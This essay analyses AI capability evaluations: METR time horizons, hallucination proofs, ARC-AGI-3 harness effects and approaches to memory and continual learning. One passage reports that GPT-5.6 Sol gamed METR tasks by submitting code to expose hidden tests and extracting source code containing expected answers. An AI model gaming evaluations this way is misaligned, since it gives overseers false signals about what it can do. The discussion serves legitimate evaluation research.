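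*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in under three years. These models all generate text token by token, so the trend is strong evidence against the premise that such models can't keep reducing their lasting errors. Retraining and scaffolds may not explain all of the growth, though, since developers don't disclose every change they make to the network.

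METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with a new suite that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

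The update also includes work that a program can't easily score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These failures may reflect the kinds of task on which models have trained, since reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is slow or difficult to verify. They don't look like small slips accumulating over a long task.

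### What the horizons can't measure

Estimates of long time horizons are much less certain than estimates of short ones. The task suite METR introduced in its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, had 228 tasks, and only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. Cotra (2026), a METR staff member, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving too few failures to set an upper bound. METR called any estimate above 16 hours on that suite unreliable, so the table gives only a lower bound for Mythos Preview.

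Cheating creates a different problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same type of scaffold. In some tasks, Sol submitted code designed to reveal hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of its horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores those runs:

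- Counting them as failures, METR's usual practice, gives 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several informative long tasks then have no data.
- Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

METR considers none of these estimates a robust measurement. Cheating shows some skill at finding weaknesses, but it doesn't show that the model could have completed the work as intended, so the third estimate provides little evidence about errors over long tasks.

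High success rates are hard to measure too. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, and those would have to be very short. The estimate also depends on the choice of curve. Ord notes that the Weibull distribution puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's curve implies, and the data don't clearly favour either. Much useful work needs 99% reliability, so the uncertainty matters for the economic case.

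Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too contrived to tell us much about AI replacing workers. He quotes METR's own list of differences from real work: a program scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom tight, and very few tasks are "punishing". The last difference bears directly on LeCun's argument, because tasks that rarely punish mistakes will make them look easier to recover from than they are elsewhere.

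Data from inside AI companies suggest that horizons on real work are much shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for flawed tasks and tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. It estimates that METR's trend would suggest horizons 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI, although that comparison relies on horizons extrapolated from another index of AI capability.

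Part of the gap comes from how people time the tasks. METR's human times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who already knows the project, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites estimates that this could account for a factor of up to ten. OpenAI's agents also did much better at some kinds of work than others, succeeding on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Failures seem to cluster in real work as well. Still, success on the longer tasks more than doubled within seven months, so reliability is improving there too, though from a much lower level.

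### Whether hallucination is inherent

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. It can do particular harm on a long task, because the model may treat the statement as true and base later steps on it. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no language model can avoid hallucination entirely. They represent the truth as a function f that gives the correct output for every input, and count any output that differs from f's as a hallucination.

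Their proof uses diagonalisation. They list all the models in some computable family as M₁, M₂, … and all possible inputs as x₁, x₂, …. They then define f so that f(x₁) differs from M₁'s output on that input, f(x₂) differs from the outputs of both M₁ and M₂ on that input, and so on. A computer can calculate f, but every model in the family gets it wrong on infinitely many inputs.

The theorem isn't evidence that AGI needs a new architecture, since the same proof applies to any computable family of programs, including whatever might replace the transformer. It also doesn't show how often a model will be wrong about questions people ask, because the proof constructs f specifically so that the models fail. Its definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever f has a different answer, although most people would call that response honest.

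Kalai, Nachum and colleagues focus on this last distinction in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025). They trace hallucinations first to pre-training. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect a model fresh from pre-training to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

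Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" when it is unsure, but most tests discourage this. They typically award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the score. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − 3(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 0.75.

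OpenAI illustrated the effect with two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. A ranking by correct answers alone would put o4-mini ahead, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

The two papers are compatible. No program can answer every question correctly, but a program can decline to answer when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that answers only from a fixed database and a calculator, and otherwise says it doesn't know. This system never hallucinates, but it is far from general intelligence. The difficult part is recognising uncertainty reliably while remaining useful. An agent that stops halfway through a long task because it is unsure can look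 up the missing fact or ask someone, but an error it doesn't notice carries over into every later step.

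## Tools and scaffolds around a fixed model

A language model can only produce text, so its scaffold has to look up facts and run programs for it. The scaffold also determines how much of the earlier work the model can still read a hundred steps later. Running the same model, with its weights unchanged, in two scaffolds helps show whether a failure comes from the model or the scaffold.

### The agent loop

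Suppose someone asks an agent to find out why a program crashes. The work goes round in a loop:

1. The scaffold assembles the context, which contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools, the user's request and the history so far.
2. The model reads all of it, writes some reasoning and ends with a request in a fixed format, for instance to run the program's tests.
3. The scaffold recognises the request and runs the tests.
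4. The scaffold adds the output to the context, say an error message that points to line 212.
5. The model reads the longer context and makes its next request, perhaps to open the file at that line.

The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the scaffold reaches a limit on steps or cost.

The history grows with every turn and eventually no longer fits in the context window. The scaffold can then delete the oldest messages (truncation) or replace them with a summary (compaction). Truncation may remove an early observation needed to understand the rest. Compaction keeps the gist, but the model writing the summary has to guess which details will matter. Shortening the history can help even before the window is full, because models tend to perform worse as their context grows (context rot). *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang et al., 2026) describes this as a trade-off in which saving less makes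 the relevant facts easier to find but discards details whose importance only becomes clear later.

The scaffold also either keeps or discards the model's private reasoning. If it discards the reasoning, the context still shows that the model opened a file ten steps ago, but not why or what it concluded.

### What an ARC-AGI-3 score means

ARC-AGI-3, a set of games described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), provides the clearest measurements of how much these choices matter. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has up to five keys, an undo and a click, and must work out what the controls do and how to win without instructions. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has already learned.

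The score rewards learning a game in few actions. If people typically need h actions to complete a level and the agent needs a actions, the agent's score for that level is

S = min((h/a)², 1.15)

Level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2 and so on, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21. An agent that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or 29%. If it needs twice as many actions to complete those levels, it scores 7%. An agent can therefore make a fair amount of progress and still get a low score.

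Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason at length or call tools between moves without losing points. This makes the choice of scaffold especially important.

### Two settings and GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's July 2026 experiment changed only how the harness handled the conversation history. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each board takes at least 4,096 characters, so at most 42 boards fit, but a game can take hundreds of moves.

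OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many output tokens. It reasoned less before each move because it no longer had to work out the game from scratch. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level in official tests.

OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games. People can solve every game in the benchmark, but the average is below 100% because individual testers may give up on some levels or play slowly, and the squared ratio penalises slow play heavily. Sol was therefore still behind the average tester, but the gap was much smaller than with its official score.

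The Decoder reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of programming interface that lacked some features. If it had, giving every company identical settings would not have tested the models on equal terms.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September, ARC Prize ran its own tests of GPT-6 Astra under both conditions, on games it keeps private. The Standard harness left Astra with only its own notes, while the Provider Adapter harness retained Astra's reasoning and used compaction. ARC Prize ran each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

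| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

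Reasoning effort made a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the Provider Adapter. With reasoning turned off, Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter, well above its best result in the Standard harness. There should be little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so compaction and a fuller history presumably account for most of the adapter's advantage. A model that has lost its earlier conclusions can work some of them out again by reasoning more, but even maximum effort in the Standard harness did not close the gap with the adapter.

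Every run in the adapter also cost less than the cheapest run in the Standard harness. On games Astra solved in both at the same effort level, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times faster. It was still more expensive than human players, whom ARC Prize paid about $12.78 per game attempted plus $5 per game completed.

ARC Prize's policy is to test each setting once, so the small differences within the adapter column mean little. They still affected the headline number, which TNW found was 98.6% in OpenAI's draft for journalists and 99.99% in the published announcement. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, quoted in the TNW article, call it "benchmaxxing" when a company reruns evaluations under different conditions until the number improves. All six adapter scores are above 96%, so picking the best score this way can explain only a few points, far less than the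 difference between the harnesses.

ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models learned to finish the games. The human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public and is the median number of actions among those who completed each level. In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than this baseline. ARC Prize now describes a nearly binary pattern in which a leading model either fails to understand a game or plays it about as efficiently as a person. The comparison covers only the adapter runs, so it doesn't establish that Astra learns as efficiently as people when it relies on its own notes.

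Those notes were still sophisticated. Astra invented a shorthand for each game. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" recorded a sequence of changes to two mechanisms. Another note recorded the turn, the player's coordinates and direction, and whether the player was carrying anything. ARC Prize had seen other models take notes like these, but less precisely.

### Adding code and a complete record

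By default, ARC Prize does not let models run code, so Astra had to search for plans by reasoning alone. PRO-LONG, a harness by Fox and colleagues, adds a coding environment and a file that records every move, the plan behind it and the resulting board, without summarising any of it. The model searches the file with text commands or Python programs and loads only the parts it needs into its context window.

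ARC Prize also ran Astra in this harness and found that it built a set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then one with rules for combat and one that modelled the guards' patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened on the board. ARC Prize notes that its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratchpad, so it treats such results as the joint performance of a model and its tools.

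Fox and colleagues tested which parts of the harness mattered by comparing it with an ordinary coding agent that could write files but had no automatic record. Across three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5), the automatic record raised scores on the public games by 15.7 to 21 points. GPT-5.5 rose from 24.0% to 41.2%. It had scored 0.4% in the official test, without code and on different games.

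GPT-5.5's score depended heavily on its tools. It scored 23.1% when it could only read the record and 27.2% when it could also search for text. Adding Python raised the score to 38.3%, and letting it write and edit files brought it to the full 41.2%. The notes it wrote for itself mattered little when it had the complete record. Its score barely changed when the researchers erased all its other files after every call, while the agent without the record lost about four points when its files were erased.

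The size of the context window mattered even less. When the system had to compact its context at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000, GPT-5.5 scored 44.3%, slightly higher than before but within the margin of error. The agent without the record did worse with the smaller limit. Some records ran to more than 320,000 lines, but the model looked at only a small part of them at a time. This weakens the argument that a long task requires an architecture with an equally long working memory, at least when the task leaves an exact record that the model can search.

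Even with a complete record, scores varied widely from run to run. GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2%, but 60.1% when only the best of five attempts at each game counted, so it could evidently solve more games than it did on a typical attempt.

### The claim of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5

Strands Agents, which publishes an open-source kit for building agents, reports in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that Claude Opus 5 completed every level inside a harness based on PRO-LONG. The model's official score is 30.16%, and the post treats the gap as a measure of how much intelligence goes unused without a harness.

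The two scores come from different tests. Strands does not name its task set but mentions 25 games, the size of the public set. The official score, in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), comes from hidden games played without code tools. ARC Prize tested the model only at high effort because time was short. Strands published its code but reports no independent check of its score. The result was not on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* on 25 November 2026, and scores on public games there are self-reported anyway.

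A fairer comparison uses the public games for both. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder reported that models had solved six of the 25 public games in official tests, and ARC Prize credited Opus 5 with completing five of them first. Strands claims to have solved all 25. If that is correct, the harness made a very large difference, but we can't express it as a rise from 30.16% to 99.95%.

Other teams report similar results, which makes the claim more plausible. The leaderboard lists three harnesses with scores between 99% and 100%. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5.6 won all 183 levels, and links to an official scorecard. TNW reports that Opus 5 also completed every level with a harness from Nvidia.

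But a developer can study the public games and build what they learn into a harness. ARC Prize demonstrated this in April with a leaderboard entry that scored 95.3%, the "Human Intelligence Harness", which it describes as having as much human intelligence as possible built in. The Decoder reported on an earlier, smaller experiment with Duke University. With a handcrafted harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

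Strands's harness seems much less specialised, since it supplies general tools and leaves the model to write its own programs (734 across the 25 games). Running the same code on the hidden games would settle whether it was tuned to the public ones. ARC Prize considers the public games slightly harder than the hidden ones, and for ARC-AGI-3 it accepts a submission if its public and hidden scores are within 15 points. A score above 85% on the hidden games would meet that condition and remove most of the concern about tuning.

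### Whether the ability was already in the weights

These results suggest that the models already had the ability and the official harness hid it. OpenAI's two settings gave Sol no information about the games and only stopped the software from discarding what Sol had worked out or observed. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly, but that wouldn't show that their brain had the wrong structure for solving puzzles.

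ARC Prize's policy is that people and AI should take the test under the same conditions, with no extra information or context for either. By that standard, the Provider Adapter is arguably the fairer harness, because it let Astra keep its unspoken thoughts from one move to the next, as the human testers did. In the Standard harness, Astra kept only what it wrote down. The coding harnesses, however, give models an exact record and a calculator for testing hypotheses, which the people did not have.

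One good reason to resist this conclusion is that OpenAI says it trains its models to work with retained reasoning and with summaries of long conversations. A model's skill at using its scaffold therefore comes partly from retraining, even though its weights don't change during the test. The official harness put Sol in a situation unlike the one it had trained for, which helps to explain the low score. Retained reasoning and summaries might also do much less for a model without that training.

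ARC Prize objects that a general system should manage its own memory. The Standard harness gives the model everything it needs to solve each game and leaves it to decide what to keep in its notes. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should succeed under those conditions. Astra scored 62.7% under them, so it could often succeed, but not dependably. The objection matters much less under the work-based definitions of AGI, which accept any scaffold.

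The games also suit a system that keeps exact records unusually well. They are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and nothing happens while the player is thinking. A program can therefore check a proposed rule against the whole history, and a single mismatch proves the rule wrong. Fox and colleagues observed Fable 5 doing this. A manager who wants to know why sales fell has no such record and may never be able to repeat an experiment. ARC Prize grants that Astra has met the benchmark's challenge but points out that games with fixed mechanics and goals do not capture the complexity of the real world.

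Still, a fault in the network's structure cannot explain most of the failures of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 in the official harness, because their scores changed dramatically while their weights stayed the same. How far this holds for less orderly problems is much less certain. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a system can accumulate experience over months of work, because everything a player needs to learn in these games fits into one short record.

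Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, takes a position between the two camps. He accepts LeCun's description of language models as fast, automatic pattern-matchers but denies that this makes them a dead end. He argues that they lack a layer on top that selects the right patterns, checks whether the reasoning supports the answer, keeps track of commitments and determines when to stop. One of his examples shows that a little context can greatly change a model's output while its weights stay fixed. After two worked examples in which the minus sign means addition, every leading model he tested answered 11 to "8 − 3".

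The ARC-AGI-3 results support Chang's emphasis on memory and checking, but they suggest that the layer can be very simple. Arcgentica, a rival harness, has a main agent that directs four specialists that propose theories, test them and share their findings. It scored 39.0% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.6. PRO-LONG, which has no specialists and a prompt of about 30 lines, scored 42.4% with the same model. When checking was useful, the model often wrote the checking program unprompted. Chang's own evidence comes from causal judgement and from models' tendency to agree with users. A more elaborate layer may still be worthwhile there, because no exact record is available to expose a mistake.

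### Whether the gains last

If each new model can do unaided what the previous one needed a scaffold to do, scaffolds only make capabilities arrive earlier. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed measuring such improvements by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which developers would have to multiply a model's training computation to get the same improvement without the added technique. If a web browser lets a model answer as many questions as a model trained with five times the computation and no browser, the browser's gain is five. From published results on tools, prompts, scaffolds and similar additions, they estimated gains above five for most and above 20 for some.

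Those estimates describe models from 2023 and earlier, but expressing a gain as a multiple of training computation clarifies what it would mean for the gain to last. A fivefold gain puts its users ahead only until somebody trains a model with five times the computation. The browser is still worth having if it helps the larger model just as much, because a scaffold becomes obsolete only when its advantage shrinks as models improve.

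On software tasks, elaborate scaffolds seem to offer little advantage over simple ones. METR (2026) measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. Neither product beat METR's default scaffolds. One of those, ReAct, does little more than let the model act, see the result and act again. The other, Triframe, has a second agent give advice before each action.

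This conflicts with the popular view that much of the recent improvement people noticed in real use came from Claude Code and Codex. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues for that view and says METR's chart misses the improvement because METR's own harness is almost certainly worse. METR's comparison is direct evidence that its harness is not worse for the two models it covers. One of them is Opus 4.5, and many users regarded its release with a major Claude Code update as a leap. But METR's tasks run without a person involved and a program scores the result, so the comparison would not detect whether a product makes programmers much more productive by fitting into the way they work.

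The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that some parts of a scaffold stay useful longer than others. Detailed instructions appear to become less useful quickly. The WorldModeler harness uses a prompt of about 600 lines to tell the model to build a simulator of each game and keep it up to date. With GPT-5.5, it scored 45.1%, compared with 41.2% for PRO-LONG. PRO-LONG used less than a fifth of the tokens, and its model sometimes built simulators without being told to. A complete record and the ability to run code have stayed useful longer. Fox and colleagues found gains of similar size for Opus 4.6 and for Fable 5, a much stronger player.

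Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, while the older model, Sol, scored 38.3% with a context-management scaffold that retained its reasoning and used compaction. The games were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the new model does better without this kind of scaffold than the old model did with it. Astra still gained another 37 points when it was given the same kind of scaffold. We can't tell from this benchmark whether the next model would gain as much, because scores with the scaffold are already close to the maximum.

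By November 2026, models from three companies had reached that level. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. The list doesn't include the harness used, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the score from Astra's run in the Provider Adapter, so the newer scores probably come from similar setups. A score near 100% in the Standard harness would be much stronger evidence that a model no longer needs help with its memory.

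Developers can also build a scaffold's function into the model by training on it. Chain of thought began in 2022 as a prompting technique, and reinforcement learning later trained models to use it without being prompted. OpenAI's training with retained reasoning and summaries may be doing the same for context management. If so, software will still store the history, but the model will learn what to save and how to use it, and the boundary between a better scaffold and a better model will keep moving.

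## Memory without changing the weights

A job lasts years, much longer than a game of ARC-AGI-3, which ends after a few hundred moves. A new employee spends months learning what the boss likes, which shortcuts fail and why things are done as they are. A language model's weights don't change during use, so anything it learns on the job must be given to it again as text the next day. One of the main disputes about AGI is now whether that is good enough.

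### The video editor

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, made the best-known case against this approach in an essay for the podcast in June 2025. He had spent over a hundred hours on tools to tidy his transcripts, pick out clips and help him write, and he rated the models 5 out of 10 at these tasks. A new employee might start no better but would improve with feedback, whereas the models didn't. Patel thinks people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. His video editors became very good by noticing what he and his audience liked. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI editor would understand his preferences after six months as well as a person would.

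Users can write better instructions, but Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. Nobody would learn to play that way, and he doubts summaries will work much better. Claude Code sometimes undid an optimisation that he and the model had worked out together, because the summary of the session left out the reason for the change. Ilya Sutskever later agreed with Patel about the problem, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

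Patel also found that the models do learn within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions were bad at first but became good after he had rewritten about four paragraphs. It lost what it had learned when the session ended. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but can't form new ones. The disagreement is therefore about whether developers can extend the learning in one session over months of work.

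In a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's chief executive said that broad training and in-context learning "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. Broad training gives a model far more knowledge than any employee brings to a job. In-context learning, which he considers a little weaker and shorter-term than human learning on the job, would supply the rest. He described an AI editor that would learn the job in less than six months by looking through Patel's earlier interviews and the history of edits, reading what viewers had written, and questioning Patel and his staff. Amodei thought unreliable computer use was one obstacle, and gave roughly even odds that such an editor would exist within one to three years.

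Nathan Lambert, a language-model researcher, also disagrees with Patel and sees the problem as one of systems and context. In his view, developers don't need to copy how people learn if they can give a capable model the right material. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an online essay, also argues that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Both positions call for changing the scaffold and retraining the model, without a new architecture.

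In the interview, Amodei said that few users of coding agents complain that the model hasn't worked at their company for a year. Patel answered that code is a special case, because the codebase is an external memory, and he didn't know how many other jobs have one. Amodei replied that Patel had conceded the point, because if a model can read the codebase and know what a new programmer takes six months to learn, it has done its on-the-job learning in the context window.

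Amodei's answer works for whatever somebody has written down. But Patel's lost optimisation was in a codebase too, and the code showed what he and the model had done but not why. Other jobs leave much less complete records. A model could study a video editor's raw recordings and finished episodes as worked examples of thousands of decisions. But these don't show the cuts the editor tried and rejected, or the conversation in which Patel explained what was wrong with them. Amodei's AI editor could ask about these things, but it would then need to remember the answers.

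Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection to Patel's essay. He agreed that learning on the job is valuable but thought other weaknesses usually held the models back. In mid-2025 they couldn't match programmers who had three hours for a task, and he blamed poor agency or plain confusion. This objection is weaker now that leading models can finish some tasks that take a person a week. As models get better at self-contained work, missing context is more likely to be what limits them.

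### How a fixed network can learn

In-context learning works because a model's output depends on its context as well as its weights. Amodei recalls giving an early GPT model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern. Suppose the context lists a house of 50 square metres at £100,000 and one of 80 at £160,000, and the model has to price one of 65. Attention compares the new house with the earlier ones and mixes their values according to how well they match. If it mixes them in equal shares, the result is £130,000, which is correct at £2,000 per square metre. If the prices in the context change, the same weights give a different answer. Real models combine many such operations across their layers, so they can pick up patterns far more complicated than an average.

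The simplest way to extend this to a whole job is to keep everything in the context window. A million-token window can hold several long books, and Amodei estimates that a person would need days or weeks to read that much. A job that produces 30,000 tokens of text a day would fill that window in 33 days and produce 15 million tokens in 500 days.

### The cost of keeping everything

Attention needs the key and value vectors of every earlier token. To avoid computing them again for each new token, the software stores them in what engineers call the KV cache. Each layer has several attention heads, which are separate copies of the attention mechanism working side by side, and the cache holds keys and values for each layer. With 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer, vectors of 128 numbers and 2 bytes per number, each token takes up

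2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

or about 0.33 MB, where the first 2 counts the key and the value. The full 15 million tokens take about 4.9 TB.

These are the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024. Its weights take up about 140 GB, so the cache outgrows them after about 430,000 tokens, or two weeks of the imagined job. Baseten (2026), a company that runs AI models for other businesses, concludes from this growth that lasting memory must move into the weights.

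Hardware that can hold 4.9 TB already exists. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 AI chips, has about 14 TB of fast memory, so one worker's history would fill about a third of it. The Rubin Ultra system that Nvidia announced in 2025 was to have about 147 TB, enough for 30 such histories if it stored nothing else. But with ordinary attention, the chips must also read the entire cache for every token the model writes. Processing the history from scratch takes about 225 times as many comparisons as processing a million tokens, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length.

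Amodei calls long context an engineering problem, and the arithmetic mostly supports him. Storing each number in one byte would halve the cache, and a company could keep idle histories in cheaper storage. Developers could also let most layers attend only to recent text. That redesign would reduce the memory an existing ability needs, so it wouldn't be an architectural breakthrough in the sense used here. The estimate assumes a job that consists mostly of text. Video takes many more tokens, so the estimate fits Patel's example less well.

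### Retrieval and notes

People keep the skills and important facts from their last 500 days at work but forget most of the wording, so a job may not require a verbatim record. Two methods use less compute by keeping the history outside the context window and retrieving only part of it.

With retrieval, the software divides the history into short passages and uses a network to turn each into a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software converts each new request the same way, then adds the passages with the closest vectors to the context. Mem0, a commercial retrieval system, first has a model extract separate memories from each exchange. If the software retrieves ten memories of 200 tokens each, the model reads 2,000 tokens instead of 15 million.

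This works well for explicit statements. If Patel told his editor in March that he dislikes background music, a search about music in June will probably find the remark. Lessons that must be inferred from many examples are harder to retrieve this way, and the method handles them badly. An editor might learn from forty corrections that Patel cuts any joke that needs explaining, but no single passage contains that rule, and a search for a new joke may not find the old ones.

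Notes can fill this gap, because a model can write down the general rule once it notices it. The scaffold then inserts the notes at the start of later sessions. But as with compaction, the model has to guess what will matter later. A wrong note can do more harm than a missing one, because every later session starts from it.

### Learning from material already in the window

None of these methods helps if the model can't use the information in its context. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability separately from storage and search. Domain experts wrote 500 contexts containing information unlikely to be in models' training data, such as the legal system of an invented country, the manual of a new product or a set of experimental measurements. Each context comes with several tasks (1,899 in all) and contains everything needed to solve them. GPT-5.1 graded every answer,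 including its own, against a list of yes-or-no criteria, and two other models agreed with its verdicts more than 90% of the time.

The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and the average was 17.2%. Without the context, a model solved less than 1%, so the models were learning something from the text. They did worst when they had to find a rule in data or work within a simulated environment. GPT-5.1 solved 18.1% of those tasks, and the average was 11.8%.

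One example involves software for delivery drones. A user asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous material and told the model to bypass the safety checks with a function that doesn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro refused to use the function, as the documentation required. But its alternative plan left out the drone's number, its destination and the request for airspace, which was also compulsory under the documentation. The response met two of the four criteria.

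The marking makes the scores look worse than the models' understanding probably was. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets every criterion, and there are 16.6 criteria per task on average. A model that met each one independently 92% of the time would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. Failures probably cluster, so 92% isn't an estimate of what GPT-5.1 achieved, but a score of 23.7% doesn't mean that it misunderstood three quarters of the material. Some failures were also about format. Of GPT-5.1's failed answers, 35% broke a formatting instruction, while 55% ignored something in the context and 62% misapplied it. (An answer can fail in several ways.)

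These failures are still a problem for Amodei's position, because the inputs are short. They average 10,400 tokens, about a third of the 30,000 that the job produces in a day. A larger window wouldn't help a model that overlooks a requirement in a text of that length. Thinking for longer raised GPT-5.1's score only slightly, from 21.2% at low reasoning effort to 23.7% at high effort. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tested twelve representative scaffolding methods on the same benchmark and found limited gains over giving the model the full context.

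All five models in that comparison were also less accurate on longer inputs, at every level of reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.5 declined most, with a drop of over 20% between the shortest inputs and the longest. Part of the decline may be due to the tasks rather than the length, because the hardest category, finding rules in data, also has the longest inputs, at 16,700 tokens on average.

Patel raised the same worry with Amodei, who said models can degrade when developers train them on short contexts and then serve them with long ones. If so, training on long contexts would fix the problem, though it costs more. Dou and colleagues tested models from late 2025. Newer models may well hold up better, but improvement isn't guaranteed. GPT-5.2's success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower than GPT-5.1's.

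### Improving from one task to the next

CL-bench gives the model everything it needs to learn, whereas an employee has to discover most of it. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the first half of 2026 on the harder problem of discovering that information. (Its short name is CL-BENCH, but it is unrelated to the benchmark by Dou and colleagues.) A system works through a series of related problems in one environment, where experience with the early ones should make the later ones easier.

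In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused. An agent that remembers how the database works should need fewer queries over time. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. Other series involve tracking radio transmitters that stop transmitting for long periods, fixing code in one repository, forecasting sales and disease outbreaks, and playing poker against opponents with fixed habits.

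A better model will earn more reward even if it learns nothing along the way. The researchers therefore run every system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with its memory wiped before each problem. If the average rewards are r₁ with memory and r₀ without it, and the maximum is r_max, the normalised gain is

g = (r₁ − r₀)/(r_max − r₀)

If a system averages 0.2 out of a possible 1 without memory and 0.4 with it, it has gained 0.2 of the 0.8 it could have gained, or 25%. The best system gained about that much.

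| Model | Memory method | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history in context | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, with compaction | 23.9% | $38.60 |
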